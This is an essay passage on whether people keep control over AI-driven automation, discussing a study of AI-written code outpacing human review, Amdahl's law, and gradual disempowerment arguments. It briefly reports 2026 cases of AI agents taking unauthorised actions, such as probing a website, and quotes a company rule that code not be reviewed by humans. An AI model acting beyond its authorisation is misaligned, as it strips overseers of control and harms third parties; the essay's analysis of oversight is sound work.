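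The 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. One reason it gives is that inventors often arrive at the same device independently, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ellul reached a similar conclusion, but he was appalled by it.

Simultaneous invention shows that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but people may still be able to decide how to use it. French and Italian engineers had access to the same nuclear physics, yet France came to make most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy shut its reactors after a referendum in 1987. The founders could answer that Italy had other ways to make electricity, and that no country could do without full automation while its rivals had it. This is a serious argument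 about competition, but governments can sometimes agree to limit competition.

Even the comparison with a stream allows for more human control than it seems to. If a start-up can bring full automation forward by ten years, a government might be able to delay it by ten years. That delay could give people some control by leaving enough time to pass laws on who receives the income, or to find out how to correct the systems before everyone relies on them.

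### A company that doubled its output of code

Programmers at software companies usually submit each set of changes as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the company's code. Researchers can therefore count how much people produce and how much of it others check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026.

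In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests a month within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written with AI.

He and colleagues did not credit AI with all of this. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and used the output of coworkers in the same months to account for other changes. Their main estimate was that AI increased output by 46 per cent. The developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

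The number of people reviewing the work grew much more slowly than the work:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly ninefold. The number with a reviewer's comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people did not do less checking in total. But the code grew faster than the checking, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

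He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company undid no larger a share of its changes than before, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would not detect a fault that appeared a year later, or code that nobody understood well enough to alter. Still, if the AI reviewers catch as many mistakes as tired human reviewers did, the company has lost little by relying on them.

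The technology officer set the aim and could have withdrawn it. A reviewer could reject any change she looked at, and the programmers could undo most faulty changes afterwards, unlike the pilots of the 737 MAX, who could not undo a dive. So people at the company still had a good deal of control, though they exercised it less by inspecting changes beforehand and more by repairing them later. Developers were not always free to refuse the tools. The sample included 113 who never adopted them, but He and colleagues mention that another company, Coinbase, dismissed engineers who would not use them.

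The study supports parts of both theories. The gain was about 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's code but only 12 per cent, and not statistically significant, in parts begun before 2022. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption, since old systems and habits slowed the change. However, the company reached its target in ten months, and in that time moved much of the checking to machines instead of training enough people to do it. Other industries will probably change more slowly, because software is one of the easiest kinds of work to automate and this company put no limit on what its staff could spend on AI.

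The pattern extends beyond one firm. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributions from people with little responsibility for the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, possibly because their tasks were easier, an explanation the study suggests examining.

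Programmers disagree about whether to resist this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to faster work and another that wants a person to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some of its critics reply that humans "own the merge button". They do, but the button gives them control only if they know when to press it. The Lion Air crew had the switches beside the captain's seat but did not know when to use them.

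### Why faster machines make human checks expensive

The same problem appeared at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the company's bottleneck. Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow.

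Suppose that writing takes a share *p* of the time a piece of work needs, and AI makes the writing *s* times faster. The whole job then becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If writing takes 60 per cent of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the job as a whole becomes only about 2.2 times faster, because the human review still takes as long as it did.

The same calculation shows why managers come under growing pressure to drop the review. Before AI, skipping it would have made the job about 1.7 times as fast. Once AI cuts the writing time to a tenth, skipping it makes the job about 7.7 times as fast. The review takes as long as before and may be just as useful, but it now accounts for most of the time. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that firms will find close human oversight harder to maintain as AI improves. Firms may not always give it up, though. An airline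 could save time by skipping inspections, but its passengers, regulators and insurers would object.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, describes how quickly AI has taken on research tasks. In one test, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its data and code. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

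A test like this measures what a model can do, so it cannot show who controls research done with the model's help. A professor who leaves a quarter of her laboratory's projects to graduate students may still direct every project, or she may sign reports she hasn't read.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three futures Anthropic considers. Progress might stall, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. AI might keep making people more productive while people retain "directional control". Or AI systems might eventually improve themselves without people. Anthropic places itself on the second path, where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000.

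People with directional control can set an institution's aim without being able to correct its work. If 100 people oversee AI that does the work of 10,000, each has less than five minutes in an eight-hour day to check the equivalent of one worker's output. They would have to rely on samples, alarms and other AI systems, as managers of large organisations already rely on auditors. This may be enough to catch faults they know to look for, but it is much less likely to catch those that nobody has thought of, as the greenhouse and the ozone layer showed.

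### Stopping, and stopping alone

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had taken actions the developers had not authorised. Several companies then paused some of their training.

These decisions are good evidence against the view that nobody can stop the process. The companies had set the aims, and their managers halted some of the work when the results worried them. The decisions also fit the view that companies have ordinary business reasons to keep control, since few customers want a program that ignores its instructions. But the pauses came after agents had overstepped their limits, so the companies had failed to prevent those actions.

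The founders of Mechanize could reply that a delay is what they predicted. A short pause does a company little harm, so it can't show whether the same company could stop for two years while its competitors carried on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic itself argued that if one laboratory paused alone, this would only change who was in the lead. It called for an arrangement that would let laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so.

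That is the right kind of remedy for competition, as it was for chemicals that destroy ozone, but it may be harder to apply to AI. Monitoring stations could detect a banned gas in the air, but a training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would need access to the computers or to records of their use. A company in the lead could also benefit from rules that keep its rivals behind, which is a reason to examine its proposal carefully but not to dismiss it.

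The companies had the power to stop the training. Someone whose website an agent had probed could complain or sue afterwards, but could not have stopped the training and might not have known about it. So the pauses show that some people can still steer AI companies, but it remains unclear how much everyone else can.

### Votes, law and property

Much of people's power does not depend on their work. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in many countries hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Shareholders receive dividends whether or not they work for the company. A court may order a ministry to provide schooling for a disabled child who will never pay taxes. If people can keep their votes, shares and legal rights, they could lose their jobs and still direct what governments and companies do.

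Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes and rights also depend on people being needed. Laws work because officials apply them, and a government that ignored an election would risk soldiers refusing orders and workers going on strike. If AI replaced these officials, soldiers and workers, the government would have less to fear. Pensioners show that an individual can have power without working, but they live among people whose work the country still needs, many of whom are their children or expect to be pensioners themselves. Their case doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost none of its citizens, which nobody has yet seen.

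Norway is a partial test. It was a democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it still is, although its oil fund now pays for about a quarter of the government's budget. Many other oil states are authoritarian, but a good number of them already were before the oil. This suggests a windfall is less dangerous where voters and courts are already strong. The test is only partial because Norway still needs its people, who staff its hospitals, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army.

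Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership does not preserve power when the economy changes quickly. This would apply even to people with shares in automated firms, who would grow richer as the firms did and so might seem safer than people with only a vote. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to industrialists. The example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because many of those families stayed rich for generations and they lost their political power to other people.

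Small owners have a further protection because the rich also want courts that enforce contracts and stop theft. A government that confiscated ordinary people's shares would alarm the largest shareholders too. But this protection has limits, as it did in the eighteenth century, when English landowners in Parliament defended their own property while passing acts that enclosed common land and ended many poorer people's right to graze animals on it.

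The reply by Kulveit and colleagues therefore seems right that votes, law and property would be weaker if nobody needed people's cooperation, but it does not show that they would be worthless. Laws also last because judges believe in them, officials are used to following them, and powerful groups do not trust one another without them. Any estimate of how long those supports would last on their own is a guess.

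Votes give people more influence while institutions also need their work. A parliament could require a human decision before the police arrest someone or an agency stops a family's benefits, and require that enough people stay trained to make those decisions well. Kulveit and colleagues regard most such limits as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs to follow, the more firms and governments gain by evading it. They also acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

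Some kinds of human review cost far more than others, however. Requiring someone to read every line of code would cancel much of what AI adds. He and colleagues instead advise companies to set targets for how much people review, decide in advance which changes may go through without review, and keep track of the code that no person has examined. A ministry could do the same with its decisions at modest expense, but it would have to do so before dismissing the staff who know how those decisions used to be made.
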